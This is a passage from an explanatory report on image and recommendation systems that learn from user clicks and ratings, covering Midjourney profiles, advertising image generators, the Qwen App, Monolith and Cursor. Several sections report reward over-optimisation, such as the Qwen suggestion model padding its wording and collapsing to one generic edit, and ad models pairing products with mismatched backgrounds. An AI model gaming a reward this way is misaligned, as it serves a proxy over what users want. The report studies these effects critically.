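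Ten human experts who studied the same kind of history for 200 test cases predicted the user's choice correctly 57.60% of the time, against 60.45% for the model. Some choices probably depend on mood or chance and can't be predicted from any history. The two images in each Pick-a-Pic pair also come from the same prompt, so the differences between them can be slight.

Longer histories seem to contain much more information. During early development of Niji's profiles, niji・journey invited ten people to give about 10,000 ratings each, and three of the resulting styles were identical. The organiser then admitted that he had filled in the ratings three times himself after two people didn't turn up. The developers concluded that a profile of that size is as unique as a fingerprint. Ten people are too few to establish that, but the episode shows that the same person's choices can produce the same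 profile more than once, and that a style could identify someone who thought they were anonymous.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, tested Midjourney's style profile before V7 by rating 5,445 pairs of images in a week. He could definitely see the difference, and the profile helped him get away from what he calls the "Midjourney look", with its many colours and single centred figures, especially sexualised women. But he felt he gained very little after the first 400 or so ratings, which roughly matches Midjourney's later statement that a profile is fairly stable by 200.

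He blames the way Midjourney chose the pairs. They looked random to him, so the two images differed in every respect. If someone prefers an abstract painting to a photograph of a swimsuit model, her choice doesn't show whether she dislikes swimsuits, photographs or something else. Images also repeated, and the swimsuit photographs kept appearing long after he had made his view of them clear.

Gwern's argument has a mathematical side. If a system already expects a user to pick the first image with probability p, the average information in her answer, measured in bits, is

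H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A comparison with an even chance of going either way gives 1 bit of information, and one that can be predicted with 95% confidence gives about 0.29, so one uncertain comparison gives more information than three predictable ones. He thought that a good preference model should be able to predict over 95% of his choices by then, and guessed that 50 well-chosen pairs might be more useful than the 1,500 or more he was judging. The formula gives an upper limit, because an even chance can also mean that the user doesn't care which image wins, in which case her answer carries no information about her taste.

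Gwern's account is one person's impression, with no blind comparison, and another user who replied to him had a better experience. That user had ranked about 2,000 images, most of which he considered bad, and still found that the profile captured some of his key tastes. Gwern also suspected that Midjourney might be putting its own ranking needs ahead of his profile. Random pairs would make sense if the company also wanted the ratings for a shared reward model, but it hasn't said that it does. V8.2's larger and improved pool of images for new profiles should help with the repeats and the poor pictures, but it won't necessarily lead to better-matched pairs.

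### Users adapt too

A generator can seem to be learning when it is the user who is learning. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) collected prompts from a Midjourney Discord channel between 23 January and 1 March 2023. They kept 169,620 prompts and sorted them into 107,051 threads, each containing one user's attempts at a single picture. The model didn't adjust to users during these exchanges, so any steady change within a thread had to come from the user.

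They first compared the prompts whose images users had upscaled, which they took as a sign of satisfaction, with the rest.

| | Upscaled | Not upscaled |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 16.67 | 14.78 |
| Share of "magic words", such as "8K" or "highly detailed" | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| Share of repeated words | 4.0% | 3.5% |

In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, users gradually moved towards the upscaled pattern. Their prompts became longer and more repetitive, and the share of magic words grew. In threads that started with long prompts, the prompts tended to get shorter, while in those that started with short prompts they got longer. Both ended up at a similar length, as if a certain range worked well with Midjourney.

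Users' prompts change partly because they notice what they had left out. But magic words and repetitions add little to a description, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues take their increasing use as evidence that people were also adopting the language the model handles best, perhaps without noticing. The effects are small. In 58.2% of cases, a classifier given only the prompt correctly predicted whether the user had upscaled the image, compared with 50% for guessing.

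The study is relevant to Jim Fan's guess that Midjourney used upscale clicks as a reward signal. A company that trains on upscaled images and their prompts treats the prompt language users picked up from the old model as a natural human preference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that the next model could then favour that language even more, though they didn't train a model to test this.

### What a profile can and can't put at risk

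A profile can narrow the range of images a user sees. If she makes images with her profile, likes the best ones and adds them to a moodboard, she is repeating FABRIC's feedback loop slowly and by hand. The size of the effect on Midjourney is unknown, because Midjourney hasn't published any measure of how much its profiles reduce variety, and the collapse in FABRIC comes from how that method copies from reference images. Her ratings may also be careless. Gwern found that after rating many pairs he had to force himself not to pick the glossy, unoriginal image, and a profile built on such tired choices would give her more images of that kind.

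A personal style profile could also make images more persuasive. The developers at niji・journey imagined an advertiser selling socks with an anime character calculated to match the viewer's preferences perfectly. This would require only access to the profile and a reason to use it against the viewer's interests, with no change to the generator's weights.

A profile alone can't change the images of people who don't use it. Users can spread a look by sharing codes, but each person has to choose to paste the code. Everyone's images drift only if the company trains the shared weights on users' choices, which could include ratings it collected to calibrate profiles, as in the rating parties.

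## Which image systems are trained on clicks, and how often?

Most published accounts of training image systems on clicks come from online shops. Shops earn more when their adverts draw more clicks, and thousands of shoppers see the same product picture, so the company can count how many click it. The other well-documented case is a feature that accompanies an image generator. Alibaba's Qwen App, a chat assistant, suggests what users might do next to a picture they have just made. Alibaba trained the model that writes these suggestions on users' clicks.

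In nearly all these systems, the part that learns from clicks writes text, and the weights that draw the picture stay the same.

### From edited faces to group tastes

An early system at Tencent used click data to choose edits to adverts, rather than to train its image model. In *AdSEE*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2023) used 20,527 online adverts to train a separate model to predict click rates, then searched for changes to the faces in an advert that would raise the predicted rate. A ready-made face generator made the changes. Faces that smiled, tilted slightly downwards or looked more feminine were associated with more clicks, which resembles the pattern of likes on CivitAI. In a five-day test in Tencent's QQ Browser app, with people screening the pictures on ethical grounds, the edited adverts had a higher average click rate than the originals.

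In *A New Creative Generation Pipeline for Click-Through Rate with Stable Diffusion Model*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used clicks to train the image generator itself. They work on advertising at Shopee, an online marketplace, and their system, CG4CTR, generates a new background for a seller's product without changing the product. A prompt model picks words such as "electronic" or "minimalistic" to suit the product and the group of users. Stable Diffusion then generates the background with a LoRA adapter, and a reward model predicts the click-through rate (CTR) of the resulting image.

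Yang and colleagues' "self-cycling" training is much closer to the offline loop of *Flow-GRPO* than to a generator that learns from its traffic. Real clicks enter through logs collected beforehand, and the reward model stays frozen throughout. In each round, the system makes ten images per product, and the reward model scores them and keeps the best five. The training program alternates between updating the adapter, using the five winners, and updating the prompt model, using winners and losers. Shoppers see images only after ten rounds, when the five best for each product go online.

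Compared with the sellers' own photos, CTR rose by 4.2% without the cycling, 8.1% after five rounds and 10.4% after ten. CG4CTR is the only system in this group that used click data to change any image-generating weights, and it changed only the small adapter on top of Stable Diffusion.

JD.com, a large Chinese online shop, then stopped training the image model. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that rewording the description of a background changed the picture far more than fine-tuning the image model did. Their system, CAIG, therefore trains only the prompt model. They turned a month of click data on 3.4 million adverts into 1.15 million training pairs and fitted a reward model to them. They then used the frozen reward model to rate new pictures for 32,000 products, and trained the prompt model on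 those ratings through DPO.

The training also made products less likely to suit their backgrounds. Advertising professionals judged pictures of 1,000 products, and the share that matched fell from 84.2% to 59.7% over five passes of ordinary DPO. For example, a sports scene may bring clicks for running shoes, and the model then puts one behind face cream. Chen and colleagues added a second training term, which rewards the prompt model for tying its description to the right product rather than to one with a masked picture or another product's text. With this term, the share ended at 79.8%. Professionals also checked the match before the images went online, so shoppers shouldn't have seen the worst mismatches, and the reported click rates don't reflect them.

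A picture with a high average CTR can still put off some of the people who see it. In *One Size, Many Fits*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of shoes, for which younger and older shoppers preferred different backgrounds. They used three weeks of JD.com's logs from 40 million users to sort each product's viewers into at most five groups, about 610,000 in all. The prompt model receives a numerical description of the group along with the product, so it can write a different background for each group using a single set of weights. In effect, each group shares a taste profile that shoppers don't set up or switch on themselves.

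In a one-week trial on 10,000 products, the click-through rate was 1.46% with the prompt model before preference training and 1.54% with the version trained with group information. That is a relative gain of 5.5%, or eight extra clicks per 10,000 showings. The version without group information gained only 1.4%.

### How well a model can predict clicks

All the systems so far depend on a model that predicts which image people will click, and such models are often wrong. Chen and colleagues' reward model picked the image with the higher click-through rate from a pair 58.6% of the time on JD.com's data and 56.2% on a public collection, where chance is 50%. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o did about as well as chance. Lu and colleagues report a 4.7% improvement over Chen and colleagues' model after adding information about the user group.

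A reward model that is right 58% of the time gives the prompt model the wrong answer in the other 42% of comparisons. Over many thousands of pairs, random mistakes partly cancel out, but the prompt model will learn a consistent bias along with the real preferences.

Some of the errors probably come from the clicks themselves. Suppose two images have click rates near p and differ by d. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of times each image must appear before a test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

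n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

At a click rate of 1.5%, close to the one in Lu and colleagues' trial, detecting a 5% relative difference takes about 420,000 showings of each image. Chen and colleagues accepted training images with as few as 50 showings, which would bring less than one click on average, and test images with as few as 1,000. In many pairs, the image recorded as the winner may therefore have won by chance. Even a perfect judge of pictures would disagree with some of those records, so 58% may understate how much the reward model has learned.

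This arithmetic also makes fast updating difficult in practice, because a single advert needs a lot of traffic before its click rate is reliable.

### Training on real clicks at JD.com

*Evolving Creatives with Clicks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 58% accuracy as the reason for not using a learned predictor. Its system, ECC, edits existing adverts, and JD.com shows the edited versions to shoppers and counts the clicks. Testing on shoppers uses traffic and takes time, which is why Chen and colleagues had used a predictor.

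The researchers started with more than 550,000 adverts already on the site. They used a vision model to describe each one by 51 attributes, including the camera angle, the position of the text and how crowded the picture was. They discarded 14 attributes that were unreliable or redundant and tested the other 37 for a link with CTR. Before testing, they adjusted CTR within each product so that a popular phone wouldn't make every feature of its adverts look effective. They used an analysis of variance to check whether CTR differed between the values of an attribute by more than chance would explain. They also used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to measure how much each attribute helped to predict CTR alongside the rest. They kept 28 attributes, based on these results and practical matters such as whether an editor could change the feature. The links are correlations and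 may not be causal, since an advert with an uncluttered layout may also have a better photograph.

Next, GPT-5.5 compared adverts for the same product that had clearly different click rates, and wrote edits that might improve the weaker one. ECC's prompt model, the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, learned from the resulting 101,699 examples to suggest edits from the weaker advert alone.

Only then did shoppers' reactions to the edits come in. The prompt model suggested several edits for each advert, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview carried them out, professionals reviewed the results, and JD.com put them on the site. For each original advert, the researchers paired an edit that had earned a higher CTR with one that had earned a lower CTR, which gave 68,704 preference pairs. They trained the prompt model on these with

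loss = DPO loss + λ × (s − s′)²

Here s is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the better suggestion, and s′ is the same quantity after the edits in that suggestion are shuffled. Brightening the background and enlarging the product should give the same picture in either order, so the extra term penalises the model when its probabilities depend on the order. The researchers added the term because DPO tends to overfit when pairs are scarce, and collecting more pairs would require more traffic.

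JD.com's clicks change the instructions given to Gemini, Google's image editor, but not Gemini's weights.

Zhang and colleagues at JD.com tested the system for a week, across 44 product categories and about 20 million showings. Gemini's image editor generated the images for every method, so the methods differed only in the source of the suggested edits.

| Source of the suggested edits | Change in CTR from the original adverts |
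|---|---|
| CAIG | +0.20% |
| ECC's prompt model with ordinary DPO | +0.68% |
| The same, with all the training examples shuffled | +1.29% |
| GPT | +3.25% |
| Gemini | +5.52% |
| ECC in full | +6.86% |

Most of the reported CTR gain did not require training on JD.com's clicks. Gemini, used as a general-purpose adviser, raised CTR by 5.52%, and ECC added another 1.34 percentage points. The results include no margins of error. If the originals and the seven sets of edited adverts were shown equally often, and 1.5% of showings led to a click, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be roughly 0.7 points. ECC's lead over Gemini is a little under twice that, so it could be due to chance.

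ECC's much larger lead over its own simpler versions is harder to explain. The researchers credit the extra term in the loss, but on their test of sensitivity to word order, the full system and the version with shuffled examples scored almost the same (0.0197 and 0.0191 on the main measure). Something else may have helped the full system, and finding out would require repeating the trial.

Real clicks are noisy too. Twenty million showings divided among 68,704 pairs is about 290 per pair. If each pair had its own two images, each image would have received about two clicks. The count would be higher if pairs shared images, but probably still far below what the rule of thumb requires. The paper says the week's showings supplied both the preference pairs and the evaluation, but the trained model couldn't have made its test images before the pairs existed. The paper gives no dates for the two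 phases.

The researchers also ranked the adverts using four automatic measures of picture quality, including PickScore. ECC came first on average, but ordinary DPO ranked above Gemini, even though Gemini had drawn far more clicks. As with likes on Twitter, scores for attractive pictures predicted clicks poorly.

### Suggesting the next edit in the Qwen App

After each image edit, the Qwen App shows three short, clickable suggestions for the next one. In *What to Edit Next*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen unit examined 100,000 follow-up requests and found that 80.1% depended on what was in the picture, so a stock list of suggestions wouldn't serve most people. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write the suggestions, but this training didn't include the editor that carries them out.

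The model was first trained without click data, on 39,500 sets of six suggested edits. To make these sets, people drew up a table of which kinds of edit sensibly follow which, Gemini 3 Flash wrote suggestions that fitted the table, and automatic checks removed the bad ones.

The clicks came from about 664,000 requests in which a user chose one of three displayed suggestions. People tend to click what is near the top of a list, so the researchers compared each clicked suggestion only with the unclicked ones above it, which the user had probably read. A click on the third suggestion could give two comparisons, and a click on the first gave none. After filtering, 173,071 comparisons remained. The comparison rule alone raised a small reward model's accuracy on new clicks from 61.9% to 69.0%. The 69.0% isn't directly comparable with the 58% for adverts, because this model predicts one person's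 choice from a short list, while the advert models predict which picture a crowd will click more often.

Reinforcement learning then used the full-size reward model. The suggestion model wrote eight sets of suggestions for each of 98,000 situations. Training scored each set and made the better ones more likely, comparing sets within each group as *Flow-GRPO* does. Besides predicted clicks, the scoring counted correct format, closeness to the model before click training, length, and variety within the set.

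The researchers needed those safeguards because the reward model gave higher scores to padded wording in all ten examples they tried. Optimising for clicks with too little restraint lengthened the average suggestion from 11.9 to 17.0 Chinese characters without adding content. When they removed every other score as a test, the model ended up offering essentially one generic edit for nearly every picture, an extreme case of over-optimisation.

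Even with the safeguards, click training made suggestions that contradict the picture more common, such as removing a hat that isn't there or making a red hat red. The reward model received the picture as input, but it had learned only from which suggestions people chose, and people can like a suggestion that is impossible to carry out. The researchers therefore added a visual check to the training. A separate vision model lists what is in the picture before it processes any suggestions, so that a suggestion to remove a hat can't cause it to list one. It then checks whether everything a suggestion relies on is present and whether the change has already been made.

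| Version of the suggestion model | Suggestions that contradict the picture | CTR | Images taken away | Conversation turns per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, no training (baseline) | 8.6% | – | – | – |
| Trained on the reviewed examples | 3.0% | +25.3% | +13.7% | +33.6% |
| Click training added | 3.7% | +33.5% | +7.5% | +32.6% |
| Click training and visual check | 0.9% | +32.7% | +16.3% | +39.9% |

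The error rates come from an offline test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro judged about 5,700 suggestions from each version, so the rise from 3.0% to 3.7% is about 40 extra bad suggestions. That rise would be weak evidence by itself, but a version with click training and fewer safeguards had reached 4.4%, so click training is the likely cause. All of the increase came from suggestions to do what had already been done. Human experts reviewed 1,276 of Gemini's judgments and found almost the same error rates.

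The other columns come from a 14-day trial that randomly assigned millions of users to each version. Adding clicks to the training gave the highest CTR, but the gain in images that users kept fell from 13.7% to 7.5%. Alibaba would have picked this version despite that drop if it had judged by CTR alone. Adding the visual check lowered CTR slightly and raised the other two measures to their highest values.

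Clicks account for a minority of the final gains. Training on the reviewed examples raised CTR by 25.3% over the baseline, and everything that came later brought the increase to 32.7%. The 39.9% rise in conversation turns also doesn't by itself show a benefit, for the reason Kleinberg and colleagues give about longer sessions. A user may take more turns because the ideas are good or because the picture still isn't right.

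### How far to trust the gains

Company employees took part in all these studies, and the trials ran on the companies' own platforms, where outsiders can't repeat them. The companies also profit from a reputation for effective adverts. Zhang and colleagues at JD.com estimate that ECC would bring in an extra 117 million yuan a year. The later studies retested the older methods, which provides a partial check on the earlier papers.

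| Method | In its own paper | In later tests at JD.com |
|---|---|---|
| CG4CTR | +10.4%, against sellers' original photos | +3.7% in Chen and colleagues' trial, which borrowed only its reward model; −2.1% in Lu and colleagues' trial; both against a prompt model without preference training |
| CAIG | +7.4%, against a prompt model without preference training | +3.4% in Lu and colleagues' trial, against the same kind of baseline; +0.2% in the ECC trial, against the original adverts |

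The rows don't strictly measure a decline, because the baselines, products and image models differ, but each method did best in the paper that introduced it. CG4CTR may have done worse later because people with a rival method applied it to a different shop. That explanation is weaker for CAIG, because several of its authors also worked on the later JD.com papers, though by then they had newer methods to promote. The results suggest that click training can raise CTR by a few percent, and that a first report will probably overstate the gain.

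Another JD.com project trained part of an image generator on judgements of whether adverts were usable, rather than on clicks. In *Towards Reliable Advertising Image Generation Using Human Feedback*, Du, Feng and colleagues collected more than a million generated adverts and had people label each one as usable or flawed, for instance because a product floated in mid-air or a massage chair looked smaller than a cabinet. They used the labels to train a model to detect flawed adverts, then used its output to tune ControlNet, the add-on that helps Stable Diffusion fit a background around the product. The share of pictures that human inspectors accepted at the first attempt rose from 70.1% to 86.3%.

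In a one-week test with over 60 million showings, images from Du and colleagues' collection, made with professional designers' prompts, raised CTR by 2.2%. In a test of similar size, Chen and colleagues found that adding CAIG's click-trained images raised CTR by 2%. The two tests were run separately and may have used different comparison images, but they give little reason to think that CAIG's 2% gain came from training on clicks rather than from having more good images to show.

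The trials were also short, most lasting a week, so they can't show whether regular visitors have a lasting preference for a new picture or click it only because it is new. CTR also doesn't measure what happens after the click. Of the shopping studies, only the one by Yang and colleagues reports revenue, which rose by 9.7%. None measures returned goods or complaints, where the harm from a misleading but clickable advert would show up.

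The Qwen App study deserves more confidence than the rest. Its trial was longer and randomised by user, and the study reports that all the gains were statistically significant. It also includes the result in which its own click training made things worse.

### The schedule behind each system

None of these papers states how often the company updates its models.

| System | Part the company trains | Signal | Size of batch | Stated update interval | Checks before release |
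|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdSEE, Tencent (Jiang and colleagues) | Click predictor; the face generator stays fixed | Click rates of past adverts | 20,527 adverts | None | People screen pictures on ethical grounds |
| CG4CTR, Shopee (Yang and colleagues) | Prompt model and a LoRA adapter for Stable Diffusion | Logged clicks, then scores from a frozen reward model | About 1 million images for the reward model; 20 million click records for the first prompt model | None; ten offline rounds before upload | Reward model picks five of ten images; no human review described |
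| CAIG, JD.com (Chen and colleagues) | Prompt model | Scores from a frozen reward model trained on a month of clicks | 1.15 million pairs | None | Professionals check that product and background match |
| *One Size, Many Fits*, JD.com (Lu and colleagues) | Prompt model | Scores from a frozen reward model trained on three weeks of clicks, by user group | About 610,000 groups | None | None described |
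| ECC, JD.com (Zhang and colleagues) | Prompt model; Google's editor stays fixed | Real clicks on edited adverts | 68,704 pairs | None | Professionals review every edited image |
| Qwen App, Alibaba (Zhang and colleagues) | Model that writes suggestions | Scores from a reward model trained on clicks, plus five other scores | 173,071 pairs | None | Slower responses, more failures or more negative feedback block a launch, whatever the gain in engagement |

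The papers also don't report whether anyone ran a second round, collecting clicks on the newly trained system's output and training on those. Yang and colleagues' ten rounds don't count, because the same frozen reward model scored every one of them. Zhang and colleagues at JD.com describe a single batch of clicks on ECC's edits and a single round of preference training. To build the version with the visual check, Alibaba's researchers restarted reinforcement learning from the model trained on reviewed examples instead of continuing from the earlier click-trained version. The companies may have repeated these steps many times since, or dropped the systems after the trial.

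CAIG and *One Size, Many Fits* both use batched retraining. Based on the reported durations, one pass takes about six weeks for CAIG, with a month of collecting clicks, five days of teaching the model about products, 20 hours of preference tuning and a one-week trial. One pass takes about five weeks for *One Size, Many Fits*, with three weeks of logs, five days of teaching, 50 hours of tuning and a one-week trial. Neither total includes the time needed to train the reward model.

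These totals don't limit how often a model can be updated. A company could train every night on the most recent month of clicks, much as some text-based recommendation systems take in new data every day. CAIG's preference tuning took 20 hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors, so daily tuning would be feasible. Human review would be harder to speed up. JD.com's professionals checked every edited advert in the ECC trial, and new pictures can't reach shoppers faster than people can check them, however often the prompt model changes.

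The selector that chooses which of several finished pictures to show can respond to clicks while the models stay the same. Chen and colleagues used a multi-armed bandit, which tries all the options and shifts traffic towards those that get more clicks. Yang and colleagues used a simple version called epsilon-greedy, which usually shows the picture with the best record and occasionally picks one at random. A shopper could therefore see a kettle's picture change soon after other people click. The papers don't report how often the companies updated these selectors.

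## Which deployed systems do learn from users within days or faster?

The systems known to learn fastest from their users are recommenders and some language models. Recommenders, which decide what videos, products or adverts a person sees, can learn from a click within minutes. Language models that suggest searches, notifications or lines of code take between a couple of hours and a day to learn from their users. None of these systems generates images, but their developers have measured some of the benefits of frequent updates and explained what they require.

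### Monolith's two speeds

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built a system called Monolith to train recommenders while they are in use. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes models with two parts. A very large table holds a list of numbers for each user, video or other item. A neural network shared by all users then uses the relevant lists to predict what a user will do. Such a model usually takes up several terabytes, most of them for the table.

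To learn from a click, the system needs the data it had when it showed the item. It logs that data under a key unique to the request and logs user actions separately. When an action comes in, a program called the joiner finds the data with the same key and combines the two into a training example. People sometimes buy a product days after seeing it, so the joiner keeps recent data in memory and older data on disk.

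Most showings end without a click, and training on all of them would swamp the clicks. The training program therefore keeps only a share s of the non-clicks, which makes clicks look more common than they are. The standard correction, applied when the model serves users, is

log-odds of a click = log-odds from the trained model + ln s

If the true click rate is 2% and the program keeps one non-click in ten, an uncorrected model would predict about 17%.

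The copy of the model that answers users' requests runs on separate machines. Sending it several terabytes at every update would take too long, so Monolith tracks which table entries have changed since the last transfer and sends only those, at intervals of minutes. Liu and colleagues give the example of 100,000 changed entries with 1,024 numbers each, or about 400 megabytes. The shared network changes much more slowly, and ByteDance sends it once a day, when traffic is lowest.

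In the best-known example of live updating, the weights that everyone shares change daily. Only the system's records of particular people and items, which are more like personal profiles, change within minutes. An image generator has no table of such records, and nearly all of its weights are shared.

Liu and colleagues tested how much speed matters using a public dataset of seven days of advert clicks. They trained a model on the first five days, then replayed the last two in order, predicting each slice before training on it. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advert above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

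| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every five hours produced about two thirds of the gain from updating every half hour. Shortening the interval from an hour to half an hour added 0.02 points. The benefit had nearly levelled off by one hour in Liu and colleagues' figures, though they conclude that the interval should be as short as possible. They didn't simulate intervals of minutes, which ByteDance uses.

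Liu and colleagues also ran a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models. On each of seven days, the AUC of the version trained online was between 14% and 18% higher than that of the batch-trained version. In the simulation, the gain was under half a percent. They don't report the underlying scores for the live test. They also don't say how old the batch-trained model was, so daily retraining might have captured most of the improvement.

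ByteDance accepts some lost learning in return for speed. It backs up the training machines only once a day, so when one fails, it loses what it has learned since the last backup. With 1,000 machines and a 0.01% daily chance of failure for each, one would fail about every ten days. In a service with 15 million daily users, each failure would lose a day's feedback from about 15,000 of them. Liu and colleagues saw almost no loss of quality.

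### Recommenders since Monolith

Many newer recommenders generate a short code for each item they recommend, much as a language model generates words. *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) describes one that finds adverts for Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app. The model trains on a continuous stream of data, and its index of adverts refreshes every few minutes. It runs alongside Douyin's existing retrieval systems, so it has not necessarily replaced Monolith. Kuaishou, a rival video app, sends new parameters to its serving machines in real time, according to *PIT* (2026).

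*Gryphon-v2* (2026) gives the most exact schedule. The model that serves users gets an update every ten minutes. Each update takes tens of minutes, so several must overlap, and the feedback in the current model is typically less than an hour old. A larger "teacher" model, which supplies some of the training targets but never serves users, changes once a day. If the ten-minute updates include the shared network, Gryphon-v2 is closer than Monolith to the popular idea of a generator that learns as it runs, though it generates lists of existing items.

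*Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) explains why companies put so much effort into keeping models up to date for gains as small as those in Monolith's simulation. It says that systems that earn revenue directly can tolerate an accuracy loss of at most 0.01%, and that a five-minute delay in updates measurably reduces accuracy. By that standard, even the last 0.02 points in the simulation are worth having. The same paper says that copying a 200-terabyte model over an ordinary data-centre network takes more than four hours, and that sending only selected changes still takes over 14 minutes.

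### Text models that retrain every day

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, suggests searches on its homepage before the user types anything. *AIGQ* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model with 30 billion weights generates these suggestions from the user's recent searches and clicks and a few facts about her, such as age and region. The model takes several seconds to respond, which is too long to delay a page, so Taobao runs it in the background when a user does something informative and stores the suggestions for her next visit.

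Clicks reach this model in two steps every day:

1. Taobao trains its click predictor on the latest logs.
2. Reinforcement learning updates the suggestion model, using the new click predictor as a reward model.

The reward also depends on each suggestion's length and how closely its wording matches a reference search, with penalties for repetition and bad formatting. A cap on the click score stops a single extreme prediction from dominating training.

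Xu and colleagues tested the daily reinforcement learning by itself for ten days, sending some traffic to a model with daily updates and some to a model without them. The daily updates consistently raised CTR and a second traffic measure. This is rare evidence from live users that frequent retraining of a generative model improves engagement, but Xu and colleagues don't give the size of the gain in the text. They also didn't test weekly updates, which might have done nearly as well.

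The larger gains that Xu and colleagues report, including 10.3% more orders, come from a separate thirty-day test of the whole system and don't show the value of daily updating. In offline tests, reinforcement learning reduced the average number of product categories among the suggestions from 7.5 to 4.7 with the ordinary method, and to 6.7 with a version that scores each suggestion separately.

Kuaishou retrains the model behind its phone notifications every day on about 3.6 billion tokens of click logs. *PushDualGen* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model, with 0.6 billion weights, that generates a code for a video the user may like and can then write a line of text to go with it. The training makes one pass over the data. Its learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, is a hundredth of the rate in the preceding stage, so each day's clicks change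 the model only slightly.

In a 14-day trial on about 150 million users, notifications from PushDualGen drew 0.43% more clicks than those from the service it was meant to improve on. The share of people who marked a video as disliked fell from 0.053% to 0.033%. Lin and colleagues report this as a drop of 37.7%, which amounts to two fewer people per 10,000. The two services differed in their whole design, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from daily retraining.

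Daily training is affordable here because the model is small. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

6 × 0.6 billion × 3.6 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹

A single high-end graphics processor running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about nine hours.

### Code models that retrain within hours

Cursor's code models are the best-documented case of a company repeatedly changing a large generative model's weights in response to its users. One of these models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

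Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward makes no suggestion when it estimates that p is lower. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and further edits it might lead to.

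The training method works properly only on suggestions made with the current weights. After each update, Cursor has to deploy the new model and wait for users' reactions before it can update again, so the method depends on fast deployment. Image developers who use a reward model in place of users, as in *DPOK*, avoid this dependence.

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If usage was otherwise the same, the model had mostly learned to leave out suggestions that users would have rejected, which helps people who are trying to concentrate.

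Jackson and colleagues report smaller changes for Composer, the coding agent that can get a new version every five hours. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Neither post gives margins of error or compares the fast schedule with a slower one, and Cursor has a commercial interest in both results.

Cursor also continues to release named versions. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), the company attributed the improvements in its May 2026 model to larger-scale training, more complex simulated tasks and new training methods. It used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for the previous version. Cursor thus supplements a conventional development cycle with retraining on users' reactions.

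### A live selector over a fixed generator

A company can get much of the effect of a learning generator by leaving the generator alone and updating only the selector that chooses among its pictures. Suppose a generator gives 5% of its pictures a watercolour look when the prompt leaves the style open. The chance that a batch of n pictures contains at least one watercolour is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5% of a generator's pictures are watercolours, the chance of getting at least one is 56% in a batch of 16 and over 99% in a batch of 100. If the selector that chooses which pictures to show learns from a user's clicks that she likes watercolours, she could soon see little else, even though 95% of the generator's pictures are still in other styles. The selector can't show her a style that the generator never produces, and switching it off immediately restores the original mix.

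Douyin's search adverts work roughly this way, with titles instead of pictures. Chen, Chi and colleagues (*HLLM-Creator*, 2025) sorted users into 256 groups by their past clicks and trained a language model to write advert titles for each group. The model writes titles in advance for the groups most likely to be interested in each advert, and a filter removes any with invented facts or banned words. When someone searches, a selector picks one of the new or existing titles.

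The system takes about five hours to work through all the active adverts, then starts again. It produces new titles several times a day from the same weights, though an outsider might mistake this for learning. Chen and colleagues at ByteDance had trained the title writer beforehand on 650,000 artificial examples. Where the selector chose one of the personalised titles, the click-through rate was 1.8% higher than with the best of the other titles. Chen and colleagues don't say how often the selector learns from new clicks.

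Feeds of AI-made video work in a similar way. When Meta launched Vibes in September 2025, it told users the feed would become more personalised over time. OpenAI launched its Sora app the same month and said its feed could take into account users' likes, comments and remixes. Both companies were describing how the feed selects finished videos, which they can change without retraining the video generator. People who post in such a feed can also see which videos do well and imitate them, so its content could drift towards whatever gets the most reactions even if the ranking system and the generator stayed the same.

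### Art that evolved with its audience

Artists built image systems that responded to an audience long before companies had click data to train on. In *Genetic Images*, Karl Sims's 1993 installation at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, a supercomputer displayed 16 abstract images on an arc of screens, each generated from a mathematical formula. Visitors chose the images they liked by standing on sensors in front of the screens. The computer then discarded the other formulas and combined and randomly altered the chosen ones to make the next generation.

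The collection of formulas changed after every round of visitors' choices, while they were still in the room. Sims said neither the people nor the machine could have made the results alone, since the visitors didn't need to understand the formulas and the computer had no sense of beauty. The loop could run so fast because it used short formulas rather than a large trained model, and making a few random changes to a formula takes almost no computation.

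Scott Draves's *Electric Sheep*, which began in 1999, moved a similar process onto the internet. The screen saver shows slowly changing abstract animations, called sheep, and draws them on its users' idle computers. Users press a key to vote for or against the sheep on their screens. Popular sheep survive longer and have more offspring, and new sheep continually replace old ones.

Users could also submit sheep they had designed by hand. Draves studied 11 weeks of data and concluded that the system amplified these users' creativity more than it optimised for votes. Other systems that seem to evolve towards their audience's taste may also get some of their best material from a few skilled contributors.

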